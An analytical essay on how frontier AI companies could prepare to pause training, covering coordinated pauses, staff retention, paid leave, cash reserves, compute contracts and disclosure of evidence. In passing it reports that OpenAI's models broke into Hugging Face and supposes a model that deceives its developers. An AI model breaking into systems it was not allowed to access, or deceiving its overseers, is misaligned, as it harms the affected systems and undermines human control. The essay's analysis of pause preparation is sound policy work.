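Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors, especially OpenAI, because a higher opinion would make its own speed harder to justify. People who see themselves as altruists also find it painful to consider that their work might do harm. Zarkesh admits to not recognising the full extent of this bias until after leaving the company.

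Rivals seem to have become more worried. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's head of safety among the signatories of the July statement. OpenAI also stopped some of its training, which is stronger evidence than these statements. An estimate of h from 2024 may well be too high now.

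However, Anthropic's belief that its rivals are less careful can be convenient and still be true. Zarkesh's argument is a good reason for Anthropic to ask outsiders to check that belief, but it does not show that the rivals are equally careful. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for recent sacrifices, including delaying its next model and moving capabilities researchers to safety work, so the company can evidently meet the bar.

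Amodei gives Anthropic's side in his November essay. He denies that the "race to the top" means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI, but accepts that a company that sets its example from the lead also speeds up the whole field. He rejects a halt to AI development because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. On the last point, he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

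That is stronger than anything in the RSP because it does not depend on what competitors do. But it is a sentence in an essay, and Amodei does not say what evidence would change his mind.

In a footnote, Amodei also accepts that a company can lead by example without being ahead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues from this that if Anthropic can influence its rivals from second place, it has less need to race for first, and that by racing it pushes the others to race too. On this view, a pause that made Anthropic lose its lead would do less damage than the company fears, and might relieve some of the pressure on its competitors.

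### A slowdown that binds every leading developer

Lost resources are a much weaker argument against slowing down when all the leading developers have to do it together. A researcher who leaves one of them over the limits will face the same limits at the others. A customer who wants a better model will not find one at a rival whose next model is also late. Investors can still move their money, but it will not buy faster progress at another company under the same rules.

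Most of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If the same limit applied to all these companies, such moves would change where people worked but would do much less to speed up AI.

Suppose a binding slowdown cuts the transfer share in the example from 0.5 to 0.1. A company that lost half its resources would still add 2.5 points of risk, more than the 2 points it removed, because its safety work would suffer. But it would probably lose much less than half, since its staff and customers would have fewer reasons to leave. If it lost a tenth, it would add only 0.5 points.

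How many places remain depends on the kind of agreement. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- They all use one auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires them to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous abilities.

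Under the first three, staff and money can still go to a developer that refuses to take part. A law can cover every developer in a country. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and notes that some useful forms of this would be legally difficult without government support.

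Even if a law required the pause, researchers could still move elsewhere. They could join start-ups, but a rule that applied to any model above a certain level of ability would cover a start-up once its models reached that level. They could also move to robotics, drug discovery or finance, which would do little to speed up the most dangerous systems. It would be a bigger problem if the rule left out some ways of improving models. If it limited only pretraining, for example, developers could move staff and compute to reinforcement learning and keep making their models more capable.

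Any rule would also affect some companies more than others. In November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, which Zarkesh calls "a true olive branch" because companies guard such data closely. A limit based on those figures might suit OpenAI better than its rivals, and Zarkesh worries that Anthropic would find it hard to separate sound objections from competitive ones. If the companies cannot agree on a measure, each could still lose staff and money to the others.

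A slowdown that bound only American companies would leave out developers in other countries, which is the most serious gap. Few American researchers would be likely to move to China, but customers could switch to Chinese models once those were better, and some investors could follow. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so the slowdown could not last much longer than that without giving up the lead. The exceptions would be if China joined or if export controls on chips held its developers back.

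## How a company can prepare to pause without losing staff and funding

A developer that may have to pause alone can reduce its losses by preparing for them. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post written after the OpenAI board crisis, proposes ways to prepare for a "conditional pause", which a company begins if its models reach some dangerous level of ability. The post argues that if a company began such a pause overnight, the backlash from staff could be as large as the one over Altman's dismissal. Managers who foresee such a backlash have a strong incentive never to pause.

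The post's author admitted to knowing almost nothing about how AI companies govern themselves and assumed they had basically no plans for a pause. The proposals are untested, and some would work much better than others.

### Warning staff and giving them other work

The post suggests an internal prediction market where employees bet on whether a pause will begin within a certain time. The company would also notify everyone if a pause looked likely within a year. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* proposes starting earlier, by telling each recruit that pausing at some point is the company's default plan.

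Warning staff that a pause is possible gives those least willing to accept one a chance to leave gradually, while the company can still replace them. In the earlier worked example, a pause cut the value of each employee's shares from $2 million to $1.8 million and raised the tipping point from 70 to 87.5 percent. If staff learn months ahead that a pause is 30 percent likely, they should value their shares at about $1.94 million, which puts the tipping point at 74 percent. When the pause begins, the tipping point still rises to 87.5 percent, because the warning does not change what the shares are worth during a pause.

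Rivals can use the same months to recruit. At a publicly traded company, a forecast of a pause could also move the share price, so the company would probably have to stop employees from trading its shares while they could see the forecast. Warning recruits before they join avoids most of this, but some good capabilities researchers will then choose another employer.

The post also recommends a restructuring plan that managers keep up to date, so that fewer people have nothing to do when training stops. One commenter suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a project or team to join if a pause began. This would help keep capabilities staff and put idle compute to use.

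Commenters disagreed about how hard it would be to move staff to new work. One commenter could think of few large companies that had suddenly done this with much of their staff, except those forced to by the pandemic. Another replied that software companies reorganise all the time and that many jobs would barely change, since people who run servers or clean data do much the same work whatever the model is for. Anthropic's transfers in 2026 support the second view, though they involved only a few hundred people.

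Switching researchers to safety work during a pause is easier if the company already does a lot of it. At a developer with 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 work on safety, each safety researcher would have to find work for nine newcomers. If 400 already worked on safety, each would have to find work for only 1.5. However, assigning more researchers to safety in the years before the pause slows capabilities research during that time.

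A plan can also fail if the company prepares for the wrong emergency. A security flaw requires engineers who can protect computer systems, while a model that deceives its developers requires people who can study its reasoning. The company would therefore need several versions of the plan, and one commenter on *Some thoughts* wanted it to plan daily once it neared its criteria for pausing. It would also need to define which work has to stop, or capabilities researchers could continue much the same research without technically training a frontier model.

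The post proposes a culture that emphasises how virtuous it is to make small personal sacrifices for safety. This costs little money and could raise what the worked example called attachment. But $200,000 is not a small sacrifice for most people, and staff are unlikely to accept it if the leaders who ask for it lose nothing. A company also has to build such a culture well before it announces a pause.

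Some people doubt that a paused company should try to keep all its researchers. In the discussion of *Some thoughts*, one commenter argued that a frontier developer's staff would be best placed to make progress on safety, because they have the expertise and a few months' lead in working with the most capable models. Another replied that the company would be a poor place for safety research during a pause, because it would still have a culture of building bigger models and deals that would make it rich if it restarted. On this view, many of its staff should move to organisations better suited to the work. A company could get some of the benefits of both keeping staff and letting them move by funding an independent institute to employ them. That would keep them away from rivals, but they might not come back when training resumed.

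### Paying people to stay

Staff who are unhappy with their new work could take paid leave, for several years if necessary. Paid leave prevents capabilities researchers from joining a rival, which is the loss that matters most to overall risk. One commenter objected that a company losing its lead would be unwise to spend its savings on paying people not to work, especially if each advance in AI costs more than the last.

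Two years' leave for 2,000 people at $500,000 a year would cost a large developer $2 billion. That is less than the $2.25 billion wasted on idle compute alone in the earlier example of a three-month pause. A company already short of cash might still be unable to afford the leave.

Leave is more likely to fail because staff do not want it. After a year away from the newest models, a researcher may be badly out of date, and anyone on leave can resign to accept a better offer. The same commenter pointed out that paying experts to stay at home keeps their skills scarce only until tens of thousands of new people learn them. Leave therefore works better for a small group during a short pause than for a whole workforce during a long one.

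Other commenters wanted developers to pay staff mainly in cash, which would keep its value if capabilities work stopped, and to buy back shares that staff already held. Employees would then have less to lose if a pause lowered the share price, and so less reason to oppose one.

Buying back shares could make staff more likely to leave, though, as the worked example showed. It is better for the company to replace shares that staff have yet to earn with cash that it pays later, and only to those who stay, like a retention payment.

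Replacing $1 million of unearned shares for each of 1,000 researchers would commit the company to paying $1 billion. It could instead promise to make up in cash whatever their shares lost in a pause, which would cost nothing unless a pause happened. If each researcher's shares fell by $200,000, the company would owe $200 million. But if each researcher's shares fell from $2 million to $1 million, it would owe $1 billion when it could least afford it, and staff who foresaw this might not trust the promise.

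### Agreements with rivals

The post's last proposal is that companies commit to pausing together, which would leave unhappy researchers with fewer places to go. In one version that Alaga and Schuett describe, developers sign a contract with financial penalties, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. A developer could still pay the penalties and keep training if it thought its lead was worth more than they cost. A developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause so it could catch up.

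Such a contract could also break American or European competition law. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer could instead sign its own agreement with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that could then require its members to pause. They think this would avoid the legal problem but leave the question to competition lawyers.

Rivals could not agree to stop hiring a paused company's staff without legal risk, although that would address the problem more directly. American authorities treat agreements between employers not to recruit each other's workers as illegal unless they are necessary to a wider legitimate collaboration. Apple, Google and four other companies settled a government case over such agreements in 2010.

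A commenter on the fictional account of a pause at Anthropic suggested a more modest step. Each chief executive could privately register that they would not pause alone but were worried enough to discuss pausing together. If two or more did so, the system would put them in touch. This would require very little, and a worried company would not have to reveal its concern to rivals that did not share it. However, an executive could register insincerely to find out who was worried.

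### Cash, compute and investors

A company can estimate the cash reserve it needs for a pause:

reserve = monthly shortfall × (months of pause + months until revenue recovers)

Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a month and expects its revenue to fall to $4 billion. If it pauses for six months and revenue takes another six to recover, it needs

2 × (6 + 6) = $24 billion

A company worth $1 trillion could raise the reserve by selling new investors about 2.3 percent of its shares. Keeping the money unspent would be harder, because the company could always use it to buy more compute. A rule that only the board could release the reserve would help, as long as the board didn't spend it on compute either.

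Compute contracts could include a right to postpone new capacity. Suppose a developer has ordered capacity that will cost $1 billion a month, and a six-month pause would leave half of it idle. That would waste $3 billion. If the supplier charged $300 million for the right to start six months later, the right would be worth buying if the chance of a pause was above 10 percent:

0.3 / 3 = 0.1

However, the supplier might rent the postponed capacity to a rival in the meantime, so it is safer for the developer to keep it and have other work ready. Alaga and Schuett relay advice to plan which projects would take over vacant compute, and to avoid promising release dates. A developer that promises no dates gets somewhat less publicity, but its customers have no missed deadline to worry about.

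A commenter on *Some thoughts* went much further, suggesting that in a pause lasting years the company might have to be willing to fire three quarters of its staff and support itself by running open models for customers. This might save the company, but it would free most of its researchers to join rivals, unless the pause also bound those rivals.

Investors who know before they buy that a company may pause have less reason to feel cheated if it does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned in its listing documents that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But investors may ignore a general warning in a long list of risks, and Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger. It would be more useful to describe what could trigger a pause, how long it might last and what it might cost,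 though some investors would then pay less for the shares. A private company has no daily share price to worry about. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reported that Altman told Fortune OpenAI would not rush to go public.

Governance rules can protect directors who accept a financial loss, as they do at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they cannot make directors accept one. Sharma wants investors to test whether the authority to stop a release would still hold after a missed revenue target. A company can make that more likely by ensuring that the people who decide on a pause do not lose pay when sales fall. It can also agree in advance which test results will require a pause, so that nobody has to argue for one from scratch in a bad quarter.

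### Reasons that others can check

All these measures work better if people believe the pause is necessary. OpenAI's directors gave no evidence for dismissing Altman in 2023, so staff were left to rely on their own suspicions. A company that pauses can give evidence for its decision, but its staff, investors and customers need to know different things.

Capabilities researchers can judge the technical evidence, and a company can show them much more than it publishes because they have agreed to keep its secrets. Investors mostly cannot judge test results, so they need to know how long the pause is likely to last and what has to happen before training resumes. Anthropic told Axios that its summer pauses were meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where it tests models. Outsiders could then look for those changes when training restarted.

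Customers will want to know whether the models they already use have the same fault. If so, the evidence that persuades staff to stay could lead customers to leave. The company should probably tell customers anyway, since they bear some of the risk and would trust the company less if they found out later.

Outside evaluators can make the company's explanation more believable. Two independent testing organisations published analyses of the OpenAI incident, and Anthropic agreed to work with one of them, METR, on a review of its own. But a company facing an urgent danger may have to stop before an independent review is finished.

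Publishing the evidence can also be dangerous. If a company reveals that a certain training method made its model much better at hacking, a less careful developer could try the same method. Alaga and Schuett therefore want developers to stop publishing related research during a pause. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggests a compromise in which companies publish summaries of test results that show dangerous abilities, but not detailed techniques for bringing out those abilities. Companies could give commercially sensitive information to a government, which could share it with the industry in a combined or anonymous form.

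A paused company could follow this approach by publishing what its model did, how often it did it and who confirmed the result, while keeping the training method secret. Rivals would be the hardest to convince because they have the most reason to suspect a trick, but they are also the best able to misuse the withheld details.

### What companies have published

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" and to ensure that its partners kept access to their existing models. A commenter quoted these promises in reply to the *Employee Incentives* post. The promises addressed funding and customers, but the quoted passage contained no measures for keeping staff.

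The 2026 version of the policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with non-binding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. None of these four areas is about keeping staff or funding. The UK government advises developers preparing for a pause to warn customers that they might lose some access and to plan how to limit the disruption. Its advice does not mention retaining employees or reassuring investors. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers' safety frameworks use thresholds to help determine when to pause, but these thresholds do not address how to pay for a pause.

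No frontier developer seems to have published a plan for keeping its staff, funding and compute through a pause. Some may have private plans, and a company has reasons not to publish every detail. For example, rivals could target their recruiting at teams listed as having no role during a pause. But researchers deciding whether to stay cannot rely on leave or deferred pay that the company has never mentioned. The company could tell staff those terms now without publishing the rest of the plan.
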